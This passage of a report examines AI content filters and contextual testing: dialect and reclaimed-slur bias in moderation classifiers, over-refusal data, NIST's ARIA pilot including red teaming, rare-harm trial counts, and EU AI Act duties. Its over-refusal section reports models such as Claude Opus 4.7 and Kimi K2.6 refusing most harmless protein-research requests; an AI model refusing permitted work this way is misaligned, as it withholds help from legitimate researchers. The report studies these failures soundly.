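Researchers first measured the dialect problem in older classifiers. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) recount in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that in 2019 Sap and colleagues found tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely to be labelled offensive. The problem came partly from the training data, since annotators labelled fewer of these tweets offensive when told the likely dialect. In 2021 another team found that a widely used service rated many prominent drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

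At least one major service no longer seems to over-flag dialect, but NSFW-T, a filter that anyone can download, does. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 4,616 image requests in five varieties of English and compared how filters scored the original and rewritten versions. NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6 per cent of harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4 per cent in African American English and 43.8 per cent in Chicano English. It scored a description of an unmade bed 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English. Random typing errors that altered the text about as much hardly changed the false-positive rate.

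OpenAI's moderation service wrongly flagged no more than 0.25 per cent of harmless requests in any variety of English. But it caught 26.9 per cent of harmful requests in African American English and 25.4 per cent in Jamaican English, compared with 30.0 per cent in standard English. Looking only at false positives would therefore make the service seem fair to these speakers. No native speakers checked the rewritten requests, and the test used descriptions of pictures rather than tweets, so the result doesn't prove that the older problem has gone from social media.

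There is less sign of progress on reclaimed slurs, insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. In a 2021 test that Sabadin and colleagues describe, four models correctly cleared only about 18 to 40 per cent of harmless reclaimed uses, although they handled ordinary swearing almost perfectly. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight newer systems and Perspective, which is being phased out, on 300 posts containing a slur against Black people, gay men or women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post.

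Across all three slurs, the systems' agreement with the community ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the slur against Black people, nearly every score was below zero. WildGuard, a filter designed for conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use. The test put the filters at a disadvantage because the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, while the filters scored the post without that information. Most of the systems date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

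Chance and Chang added an explanation of reclaimed language to the instructions, which helped some models and made others worse. With ShieldGemma, Google's downloadable filter, the estimated chance of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the filter became more likely to miss real abuse.

The problem extends beyond slurs. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang, includes ordinary terms that two classifiers rated as equally toxic to reclaimed slurs. One classifier rated gay men's slang the most toxic and the other bisexual women's, so a website that switches filters could change which group it silences.

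### Have models become less likely to refuse harmless requests?

Safety tuning produces a similar mistake, *over-refusal*, when a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one. Early tests used questions that only sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six recent models score close to the maximum on these tests, which leaves little room to measure further improvement.

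By Anthropic's figures, its models have refused few harmless requests on potentially sensitive topics, though the rate has varied. According to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, Opus 4.1 refused 0.13 per cent of these requests, Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05 per cent and Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 per cent. In July 2026 Anthropic described Opus 5's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model.

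In May 2026, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues put 141 requests for help with protein research to 19 models (*RefusalBench*, 2026). The requests came in sets of three, with the same kind of task applied to different proteins: a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous microbe, and one with possible medical and military uses.

| Model | Refused, harmless protein | Refused, dual-use protein |
|---|---|---|
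| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Refusals of harmless requests more than doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7. This brought no gain on dual-use requests, because Opus 4.5 already refused them all. Almost all refusals by Anthropic's models cited safety policy in similar words, which suggests a filter or fixed template more than case-by-case judgement. Grok 4.20 distinguished best between the groups of requests, but Grok's image tools had failed badly that winter, so care in one subject is a poor guide to care in another. A low refusal rate can also be a fault. On 15 requests that any model should refuse, Mistral Large 3 refused only 1.3 per cent of the time, while Grok 4.20 and the Claude models refused every time.

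These figures predate both the launch of Fable 5, with its near-total block on biology, and the later policy rewrite that reduced the number of diverted questions. Fable 5's filters had a much smaller effect on general use. Anthropic told users that the filters triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in tests by the company Artificial Analysis, the model handed about 8 per cent of its tasks to a weaker one, mostly on science questions. There is a similar trade-off with hacking. In Anthropic's tests of its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

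Over-refusal has become rare for most everyday questions, but for questions about biology and hacking it rose sharply in some of the most capable models before developers began to reduce it. Explaining a legitimate purpose doesn't always reduce refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models running on an organisation's own computers refused more harmless requests when the instructions mentioned criminal-law work. A court or law firm that added this context to get better answers could get more refusals instead.

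### Deciding what counts as harmful

An error rate measures how accurately a filter applies the categories chosen for it. In 2022, the image generator Stable Diffusion came with a filter that replaced some pictures with a black square. It mainly blocked sexual images and ignored violence and gore. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, calls this a normative judgement about which of the two is unsafe. Even if the filter had worked perfectly, it would have let through every picture of a mutilated body, and its error rate would not have counted these as mistakes.

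The filter also made plain mistakes. Stöckl (2022), in *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion*, used dictionary definitions of 26,204 nouns to generate 262,040 images, and the filter blacked out 4,620, or 1.76 per cent. These included pictures for "system clock", while some sexual images got through. More training could correct errors like the clock pictures, but developers would still have to decide whether to block gore. Solaiman notes that some cultures do not consider sexual content inherently unsafe. She warns that blocking sensitive topics can exclude whole identity groups, as when a ban on sexual subjects removes a discussion of being gay.

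Reclaimed slurs show why a bad policy and a badly applied one need different remedies. The hate category in LlamaGuard 3, Meta's filter, covers text that demeans or dehumanises people. Chance and Chang argue that a faithful reading would allow reclaimed uses, but the filter still flagged many of them. ShieldGemma's policy prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group, so its developers left the model to resolve the conflict.

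### What defenders of filters reply

Defenders of filters answer first that developers can measure and reduce these errors. In the dialect study, a filter trained only on standard English wrongly flagged harmless dialect requests at rates that differed from its standard-English rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When 1 per cent of the training examples were in dialect, the gap fell below 0.2 points. The test was probably easy, since accuracy was close to 100 per cent and the same language model had rewritten both the training and the test requests. But the result suggests that some unfairness comes from omissions in the training data that are easy to fix.

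Customers can also adjust thresholds and vary them by topic. On the partly synthetic collection, Perspective gave a hateful statement a higher score than a harmless one 83 per cent of the time. Yet at the threshold Hartmann and colleagues used, it missed 75 per cent of the hateful statements and flagged only 1.2 per cent of the harmless ones. A website worried about hate could have caught far more of it by lowering the threshold. It could also send flagged posts to a moderator or add a warning to them. Jigsaw advises against full automation. Hartmann and colleagues want suppliers to give customers much better guidance on these choices.

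Having no filter may also be worse for the same people, because hate drives them out of discussions. Hateful posts often name them. In one of the audit's collections, 85 per cent of the sentences that contained neutral words for minority groups were hateful, so a filter that learns to associate those words with hate is picking up a real pattern in its data. Sabadin and colleagues cite Amnesty International's finding that Meta's moderation failed to deal properly with posts targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. Meta's algorithms also amplified those posts, so missing filters were only part of the problem.

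For powerful models, the alternative to filtered access may be no access. In response to complaints about Fable 5, the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card* argues that users who dislike being sent to the weaker Opus model 5 per cent of the time would otherwise have been using Opus all the time. This argument is reasonable for someone who occasionally asks science questions but weak for a biologist whose work falls almost entirely within the blocked subject.

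Critics can object that if a website raises its filter's threshold to spare posts in a dialect, it also removes less of the abuse aimed at that dialect's speakers. Sabadin and colleagues tested five downloadable systems in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling harmful text from harmless text that resembled it. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, where changing the threshold would not make them reliable. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, a safety vendor with an interest in finding existing tools inadequate, but the test uses public data that others can check.

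### Comparing both errors for the same people

Critics of a filter often ask whether it treats groups equally, while defenders often ask whether each group is better off with it than without it. Suppose that in one month a filter wrongly removes 400 posts by members of a minority and stops 200 of the 300 abusive messages sent to them. For an equally large and active group of other users, it wrongly removes 50 posts and stops 80 of 100 abusive messages.

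The filter is clearly unfair, because it wrongly removes eight times as many of the minority's posts as of the majority's and stops a smaller share of the abuse the minority receives. It still helps members of the minority overall if receiving an abusive message is more than twice as bad as losing a post, because they lose two posts for every abusive message it stops. They are the best judges of that, and their answer may differ between an insult and a threat.

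A platform could test this by randomly assigning similar forums to one of three arrangements: its usual hate filter, a version retrained on examples that minority members labelled, or no automatic hate filter, with human moderators still acting on reports. All three would keep filters for content harmful in itself. Minority members would then judge samples of the posts each arrangement removed and allowed, and the platform would count how many minority members stopped taking part.

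If more minority members left the forums with no filter than the forums with the usual one, the filter's defenders would be right that removing it does more harm. If more left the forums with the usual filter, its critics would be right that it harms the people it is supposed to protect. If the forums with the retrained filter kept the most people, the platform would have good reason to pay minority members to label examples and keep the filter up to date.

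## How contextual tests are run and what limits them

In its ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) pilot, reported in November 2025, NIST counted wrongly withheld answers as failures, as well as harmful ones. If only harmful answers had counted, a chatbot that refused every question would have received a perfect score. NIST also published its prompts, questionnaires and some example scores, so outsiders can see how testing with people works in practice.

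### The ARIA pilot

In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report that NIST used three scenarios to test seven applications submitted by five organisations. In TV Spoilers, the chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away later episodes. In Meal Planner, it had to respect allergies, diets and preferences. In Pathfinder, it had to give factual travel advice.

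Each scenario was a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), a draft from before the pilot, matches spoilers to dangerous information such as details of biological materials. It matches meal planning to systems that work worse for some groups, and travel advice to confident falsehoods. Stand-ins protect testers, but people may try less hard to find a plot twist than a weapon, so results from one may not apply to the other.

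Every application went through model testing, red teaming and field testing. The scripted model test for Meal Planner had eight prompts, all about Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs. They covered a vegetarian, a coeliac patient, someone with a nut allergy, and someone who wanted the food "the more raw, the better". Red teamers tried to get recipes with forbidden ingredients. Field testers planned a meal of their own and kept chatting until they felt they had what they needed.

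NIST defines a guardrail as a requirement that covers both what an application may share and what it must withhold. An application violates the guardrail if it releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content. For example, a meal planner for someone with a nut allergy fails if it suggests peanuts or refuses to give any recipe.

This definition could let testers measure the rent-supplement fault. If the city listed the exemption for injury settlements among the facts that claimants must receive, the chatbot's reply about the $5,000 limit would count as a violation for omitting it, even though the reply is accurate. The city would have to write the requirement carefully, because the claimant never asked about exemptions.

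### From conversations to a score

Seven annotators made 1,582 judgements about 508 conversations. They assessed, among other things, whether the application had violated a guardrail and whether its information was useful and up to date. NIST's training slides describe how annotators learn the scheme, apply it, get feedback to align their judgements, and then go through a quality check.

The conversations were still hard to judge. Before calibration, annotators answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 964 entries for the guardrail question. They found a violation in 29 per cent of the 630 entries with a definite answer, compared with 18 per cent of 267 calibrated entries. The two sets may cover different conversations, so calibration may not explain the difference. Red teamers were trying to cause violations, so neither figure estimates how often ordinary users would encounter one.

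Testers also filled in questionnaires. Field testers rated how helpful, accurate and complete the information was, and said whether the application had revealed spoilers, ignored their diet or invented travel facts. They were also asked how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. That question comes closest to measuring harm, because bad advice does little damage to someone who ignores it. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort the attacks took.

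*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST combined its test results in a scoring tree. The tree converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. Answers to the same question are combined into a score for that question, and the question scores are combined into one score for annotators and one for users. Those two scores give a score for each kind of test, and the highest of the three test scores becomes the overall score. In field tests of the TV application, for example, annotators' judgements scored 3.58 and users' ratings 5.00, which gave a test score of 4.29. This was higher than the application's scores in model testing and red teaming, so it became the overall score.

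A developer can trace a bad score down the tree to its source. Field testers gave the TV application 5.00 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, but 0 for revealing spoilers. They seem to have wanted more information than it gave them, which a test for spoilers alone would not have shown.

### When the kinds of test disagree

NIST published example scores for three of the applications:

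| | Travel planner | TV application | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (highest of the three) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The meal planner looked much riskier in the scripted test than in the field, while the TV application looked riskier in the field. If these differences are real, a deployer could not use a scripted test as a cautious substitute for a field test, because its risk estimate can be too high or too low.

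NIST warns against comparing columns, since each covers a different application and task. Comparing rows is also risky because the tests used different questions. Model testing used only annotators' answers to five questions and combined the scores with means. Field testing added users' own ratings and more questions for annotators, and combined the scores with medians.

Annotators answered the same five questions about the field conversations, so we can compare the averages for those questions alone. The TV application averages 2.29 in model testing and 2.88 in the field, so most of its gap disappears. The meal planner averages 6.30 in model testing and 2.84 in the field, so almost all of its gap remains.

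Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the meal planner's results. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the application may handle single scripted prompts poorly, or the prompts may have been unlike real requests. The five-question comparison is evidence against the first explanation, because annotators who read the field conversations also gave low scores. If either of the other two is correct, the scripted test is a poor guide to this application.

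All these scores come from small samples. The trees draw on the views of 19 field testers and 51 red teamers and on annotations of 196 sessions, and they have no margins of error. Greenberg and colleagues therefore use the trees to describe applications rather than rank them. The overall score can also depend heavily on the weakest evidence. The meal planner's 6.30, for example, comes entirely from its scripted test, where the high scores came from small samples.

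Some questions may not have measured the applications. In field testing, three quite different products scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for superfluous information. The pilot shows that testers can collect these kinds of evidence together, but it is weak evidence that testing in context changes how an application is judged.

### NIST's later guidance and Singapore's pilot

NIST has since published guidance for organisations that want to run their own tests. Its planning manual of 18 September 2026 sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. A month earlier, it released a broader draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), where TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". Under this framework, an organisation designs an assessment in four stages, starting from its own objectives. It then runs "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks",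 which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. For example, a benefits office might hold a session with claimants as an Event and use a Block for whether they leave knowing what to do.

In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the Singapore government's media and technology regulator, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which tested products that organisations were already using. The pilot paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 deployers in 10 industries, according to *Singapore's global AI testing pilot shifts from models to real-world uses* (Damazo-Santos, May 2025).

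One of the pilot's main findings was that risks often depend on the industry, use, culture, language and organisation. TechNode Global reported that participants found it hard to settle on specific risks and tests, and that the organisers recommended involving subject experts throughout an application's life. According to an article published by Singapore's Economic Development Board, people were essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting the results.

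Participants wanted testing to become easier to buy and repeat. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) records requests for a system to accredit testers and for more automation. In response, the regulator drafted a starter kit of voluntary guidelines. The kit initially covered invented content, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack, according to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*. The rent-supplement fault fits none of these categories, so although a standard kit can save a deployer work on common risks, the deployer still needs its own list.

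### Building a test around local harms

A local harm list sets out what could go wrong in one service, who would suffer, and how a tester would recognise it. The benefits office could draw one up with caseworkers, claimants and welfare advisers, using the records of successful appeals. The DisaBench workshops did similar work for disability.

| What could go wrong | Whom to invite | What a tester looks for | What the city would change |
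|---|---|---|---|
| A claimant with exempt savings gives up | People with injury settlements | An eligible person plans not to renew | The chatbot asks where savings came from |
| A claimant misses the renewal date | People whose claims lapsed last year | The person cannot say when to renew | The office rings before closing a claim |
| The filter blocks an account of an injury | People claiming after an accident | An ordinary message gets no answer | The supplier retrains the filter or changes its threshold |

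Naming the change in advance makes the list more useful, because the office learns early whether anyone has the authority and money to make it. But a list contains only harms that somebody thought of, so part of each session should be unscripted. ARIA's field testers began with a conversation on any topic, and its red teamers could report harmful results outside the scenario.

The test also has to measure what people do with the answers. For the TV scenario, Schwartz and colleagues proposed an "exposure-perception gap", in which evaluators compare assessors' ratings of how many spoilers the tester saw with the tester's own rating of how many they noticed. For a benefits chatbot, the most worrying result would be a satisfied claimant whom a caseworker judges to have been misled.

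A comparison group would show whether the chatbot causes people to make wrong plans. The city could invite 300 claimants to bring their papers, and randomly assign half to the chatbot and half to the existing website. Each person would state a plan, and a caseworker would check it without knowing which source the person had used. This test would have about an 85 per cent chance of detecting a difference if 20 per cent of chatbot users and 8 per cent of website users made a wrong plan. *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, by Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, also combines field testing with red teaming around a particular deployment, though its worked example is hypothetical.

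### How many trials a rare harm requires

Small tests can find common faults but provide little reassurance about rare ones. If a harm occurs in a proportion *p* of uses, and the uses are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To be 95 per cent confident that the harm is rarer than *p*, testers must run enough trials without seeing it that the chance of this happening would be only 5 per cent if the rate were *p*. When *p* is small, that takes about 3/*p* trials, or about 30,000 for a rate of one harm in 10,000 uses.

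| To show that harm is rarer than | Trials, if none shows harm | Trials, if one shows harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

If each of the 30,000 trials took a tester 20 minutes and a reviewer 10, the work would take 15,000 hours, or nearly nine years for one full-time employee. Even if all 508 annotated conversations in the ARIA pilot had come from a single application and been free of harm, they would have shown only that harm occurred in fewer than about one in 170 conversations.

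Even a safe system would often fail such a strict test. A chatbot that causes harm once in 20,000 uses is twice as safe as required, but it has a 78 per cent chance of producing at least one harm in 30,000 trials. To have a 95 per cent chance of producing none, it would need a true harm rate of about one in 585,000 uses.

Repeated trials with the same people add less information than the formula assumes. Suppose 300 people each hold 100 conversations, and the correlation between outcomes for the same person is 0.05. The 30,000 conversations then carry about as much information as 5,000 independent ones, enough to rule out harm rates above about one in 1,700. The trials must also resemble real use, and reviewers must be able to recognise the harm, since a reviewer who knew only the headline savings limit could approve 30,000 harmful replies.

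How much this matters depends on the service. A harm that occurs in one in 10,000 conversations would occur 10,000 times a year in a chatbot with 100 million annual conversations, but only twice in a city service with 20,000. The city could reasonably concentrate on more common faults unless the rare harm could be fatal.

### Estimating rare harms with fewer trials

Testers need far fewer trials if they know where a harm is likely to occur. Suppose that one claimant in 50 has exempt savings, and that the chatbot's fault affects only these people. To show that the overall rate is below one in 10,000, testers need only show that the rate among these claimants is below one in 200, which takes about 600 clean trials. If the city could recruit only 100 such claimants, a clean result would still rule out an overall rate above about one in 1,700, whereas a clean result from 100 randomly chosen claimants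 would rule out only a rate above one in 34.

This method fails if the fault also affects other people. The city could guard against that by also testing some randomly chosen claimants, but a small random sample would again miss rare problems.

Testers can also break a rare harm into steps that happen more often. In an invented example, one claimant in 50 has exempt savings, half of them don't mention the savings, the chatbot fails to ask about them in one in 10 of those conversations, and one in 10 of the claimants it doesn't ask gives up. Multiplying these rates gives one loss in 10,000 conversations, and testers can estimate each rate from a few hundred observations. Each estimate has to come from people who have reached that step, because claimants who don't mention their savings may also be more likely to give up. Errors in the estimates also multiply, so if every true rate is 30 per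 cent higher than its estimate, the harm is nearly three times as common as calculated.

Generating 30,000 conversations costs far less with simulated users than with real people. But the simulated patients in the Oxford medical trial poorly predicted the difficulties real people had, so a simulation that finds no problems is weak evidence about how often claimants will be harmed. Simulations are better for finding suspicious replies that testers can then try on real users.

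### Monitoring after release

Monitoring a service after it opens reveals problems that would have been too expensive to find by testing. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 uses will probably appear within a few months in a service with 20,000 conversations a month. Monitoring also catches problems that arise from real behaviour, new rules and new versions of the model.

Somebody still has to notice the harm. If only one in 10 claimants who wrongly lose a payment complains, 20 losses will produce two complaints, which an office could easily dismiss. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters et al., 2024) finds that incident reports typically lack detail about how a risk arose and whom it affected. An office can partly fix this by recording the model version, the question, the reply and what happened to the claim, but it then has to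 protect these sensitive records.

Instead of waiting for complaints, the office could phone 200 randomly chosen households whose claims had just closed, check whether they still qualified, and ask why they had not renewed. If 1.5 per cent of closures were wrongful, the calls would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. They would also find people misled by a confusing letter, so the city would learn about its whole procedure, not just the chatbot.

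Monitoring detects harm only after people have suffered it. A gradual launch limits the number affected. The city could open the chatbot to 500 households first, call every one that does not renew, and restore any payment wrongly stopped before offering the service to everyone. This approach cannot repair irreversible harms, such as a fatal overdose, so testers should look for them before release, even if they cannot rule them out.

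### Cost, coverage and model updates

The most practical objection to contextual testing is that nobody could do it for every deployment. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting contextual information is usually slow and hard to scale. They say an organisation must either automate expert work and lose detail without realising what it has lost, or keep the work manual and be unable to scale it. Singapore's participants faced the same difficulty. They asked for more automation but found experts essential throughout.

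There are too many possible situations for even a rich organisation to test them all. In a guidebook, the US Department of Defense (2025) accepts that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Contextual testing is therefore justified only if it finds enough serious faults to be worth the expense.

Some of the best results have come from inexpensive tests. One visit to a call centre in Ohio revealed that an emergency translation tool could not read the script most local Nepali speakers use for texting. Deployers can also share the cost of testing. If 50 cities have similar savings rules, one could test how claimants describe their savings and publish the results, and the others could then check their own exemptions. Hospitals that adjust a common sepsis model to their own patients already divide the work in a similar way. *Ask What Your Country Can Do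 For You* (2025) reviews public red-teaming exercises in the United States and Singapore and argues that many countries could adopt the approach, though a public exercise cannot by itself reproduce one city's procedures.

A test result can also go out of date before anyone acts on it. Model developers released several major updates in 2026, and OpenAI's self-harm score in simulated conversations fell between its June and August models. Local rules also change, so a chatbot can start giving wrong answers on the day a savings limit rises, even if its model hasn't changed.

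A deployer can respond by keeping the same model version for as long as the supplier allows and saving the conversations from its field test. When a new version arrives, staff can put the same questions to it and compare the replies. If 300 saved questions produce no new fault, the rate of new faults on questions of that kind is probably below 1 per cent. But a saved conversation cannot show how a claimant would respond if the new model asked something different. Staff should therefore run a new session with people if the replies change a lot, though they may not need to after a small change.

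### Test users, slow effects and ignored findings

Field testing can hurt people. A claimant who takes part may believe a wrong answer and act on it at home, and a person in distress may get a harmful reply. NIST reduced this risk by choosing television, food and travel as test topics, and its plans required approval under the rules for research on human subjects. The Oxford trial gave people invented illnesses. Such precautions make tests less realistic because participants have less at stake than someone who is ill or could lose their home.

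The alternative to a careful test is often an open release, which exposes far more people to the same faults without their consent. At the benefits office, a caseworker could correct every wrong plan before the participant left. That safeguard would not be enough for a chatbot meant for suicidal teenagers, so clinicians might instead play the users or review the replies before any patient saw them.

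A short session also cannot reveal harm that develops over months. The draft ARIA plan let applications adapt to a user only within one session and left long-term modelling of users for later evaluations, so the tests would not have shown a teenager's growing dependence on a companion chatbot. NIST also planned to start with risks it could observe directly in conversations and to consider wider effects, such as those on jobs, later.

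Longer studies can measure some of these effects. A city could introduce its chatbot in a randomly chosen half of its districts and compare wrongful closures between the two halves over a year. A companion service could survey users every month about sleep, friendships and time spent on the app, alongside a comparison group of non-users. Effects on a whole society are harder to study because almost no one is left unaffected to serve as a comparison, and testing one deployment at a time will probably never measure them well.

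Improving the test does less to answer the objection that nobody has to act on the findings. New York's business chatbot stayed online long after journalists exposed its errors. NIST does not set pass marks in its evaluations, and Singapore's starter kit is voluntary. The draft ARIA plan barred participants from advertising their involvement or making claims about performance. That stops a company from presenting a research exercise as an endorsement, but it also removes a commercial reward for doing well.

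A deployer can make poor test results harder to ignore by announcing beforehand what result would delay the launch. For example, the benefits office might commit to postponing the launch if more than 5 per cent of eligible participants planned to give up a payment. Staff and journalists could then hold the city to that commitment, even if it had no legal duty to test.

### Matching the test to the risk

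Supporters of contextual testing can answer much of the complaint about cost by matching the amount of testing to the stakes. A library chatbot that gives opening hours might need only a content filter and a few scripted test questions. A benefits chatbot would need test sessions with claimants and follow-up calls. A chatbot that advises patients whether to seek emergency care would need a trial with clinicians present, a gradual launch and continuous monitoring.

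A rough calculation can help a city decide whether a service warrants its own test. Suppose the benefits chatbot has 20,000 conversations a year and wrongly costs one user in 1,000 a payment worth $2,000. Suppose also that a test has a 60 per cent chance of finding the fault and getting it fixed. Without the test, 20 people a year would lose a total of $40,000, so the test would prevent an expected loss of $24,000 in the first year and would be worthwhile if it cost $15,000. With 500 conversations a year, the expected saving would be only $600, and the city would do better to share a test with others or have a caseworker check the replies.

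This calculation treats every dollar alike, although losing $2,000 can get one household evicted and merely inconvenience another. It also favours large groups, so a fault that affects only Hausa speakers may look too rare to be worth testing for, even if it makes the service useless to all of them. A city could correct for this by setting a minimum standard for every group it serves, whatever the total saving.

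The main weakness of testing by risk is that someone has to estimate the risk before the test. The city might place its chatbot in the lowest tier because it only provides information and doesn't decide claims, but claimants use that information to decide whether to renew. A better rule would set a service's tier by the worst decision a user might reasonably make after reading its answer, and by whether anyone could reverse the result. The office should then move the chatbot to a higher tier if it learns from follow-up calls that people have given up payments they were due.

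## Who must filter and who must test

The benefits office can ring households whose claims have closed, but it can't retrain the model behind its chatbot. Only the developer can do that, and it never learns that a claim has closed. If a law makes one of them solely responsible for protecting people, that organisation will have to prevent harms it cannot see or cannot fix.

The developer usually also runs the filters and decides when to replace the model with a new version. It can compare conversations across many customers, so it is well placed to notice that a model gets worse in long exchanges. The deployer writes the chatbot's instructions and receives the complaints. If a filter blocks claimants who describe an injury, a claims office may hear about it but be unable to see the filter's score or change the policy behind it. Often a third company works between the developer and deployer,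 such as a software firm that builds chatbots for cities using the developer's model. That firm may not know how the model was trained or what happens to claims.

### The main rules in December 2026

NIST's testing frameworks are voluntary, but several laws now require filtering or testing. The EU's AI Act is the most detailed. It defines the *provider* as whoever puts a system on the market or puts it into service under their own name. A city that commissions a chatbot and runs it under the city's name can therefore be both provider and deployer.

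| Rule | Who must act | Evidence required | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Model developer | Evaluations of the model, including adversarial tests | In force since August 2025 |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Provider | Tests before release; real-world tests are optional | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Deployer | Monitoring in use; some deployers must also assess effects on rights | Postponed to the same dates |
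| EU ban on systems that make intimate images without consent | Mainly the provider | Safeguards that demonstrably work against foreseeable misuse | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| California's companion chatbot law, SB 243 | Operator | A published protocol; from July 2027, yearly counts of crisis referrals | In force since January 2026 |
| New York City's hiring-software law | Employer | A yearly independent bias audit | Enforced since July 2023 |

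### What the EU requires from developers and providers

Developers can comply with the rules for general-purpose models using evidence about the model alone. *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces Article 55 of the Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, test them adversarially and report serious incidents. Developers must also assess risks that arise from use, but they can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, and no one has to test the model where it is used, such as in a benefits office. A chart in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) also lists a duty to give documentation to companies that build on a model, with an exception for free open-source models.

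The rules for high-risk systems come closer to requiring contextual testing. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples of such systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, a provider must test a high-risk system before release, using measures and thresholds set in advance. These must suit the system's intended purpose, so a general benchmark score would probably not be enough.

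The provider's duty covers only risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. It could warn the benefits office that some claimants will misread a reply about savings, but it has no duty to deal with the office's habit of closing claims without a phone call.

Testing in real-world conditions remains optional. Under *Article 60*, a provider that wants to run such a test before release sends a plan to the national authority, which has 30 days to answer. In countries that allow tacit approval, no answer within that time counts as approval. The test can last up to six months and be extended once for another six. Deployers can take part as partners, but the article leaves it to providers to initiate the test.

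### What the EU requires from deployers

The Act gives deployers duties partly because someone has to monitor how a system performs "in a real-life setting" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 91*). The European Commission's *Article 26* lists these duties for high-risk systems. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use and alert the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Because deployers monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, they might never look for a problem the provider didn't foresee.

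Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists six parts of the assessment: the deployer's own process, how long and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to those people, the human oversight, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer then sends the results to the authority.

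Of the EU rules, this one comes closest to addressing the rent-supplement fault. An official who had to write down that claims close automatically, and that some claimants have exempt savings, might see the danger. But the assessment is a document, not a test, so the official could complete it without watching any claimant use the chatbot. In similar cases, the deployer can reuse an earlier assessment or one by the provider, which risks the portability trap.

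The 2026 amendments let deployers fill parts of the assessment with cross-references to their data protection assessment. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the European digital-rights network EDRi, warns that this could narrow the assessment to data protection risks. The amended text allows cross-references only where the data protection assessment already meets the duty, so the risk comes more from careless use than from the wording. A data protection assessment might well cover who can read the claimant's file but not whether she loses her rent money.

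The city might have none of these duties even if it were in the EU. Systems that decide who is eligible for public benefits are high-risk under the Act, but a chatbot that only answers questions about eligibility may not be.

### Access to the model

The amendments partly address the deployer's inability to inspect what it uses. If a company takes over someone else's AI system and changes its purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the company becomes the provider. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original provider must tell the new one about known limitations and failures and give it technical access for testing. Suppliers of models used in high-risk systems must also agree in writing what information and access they will give. Authorities can fine companies that break either duty.

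But the original provider owes the new provider nothing if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which it could do in its standard terms. Only new providers have the right of access, so an office that just uses a finished product must negotiate for anything beyond the instructions and other information that come with it.

### The postponement

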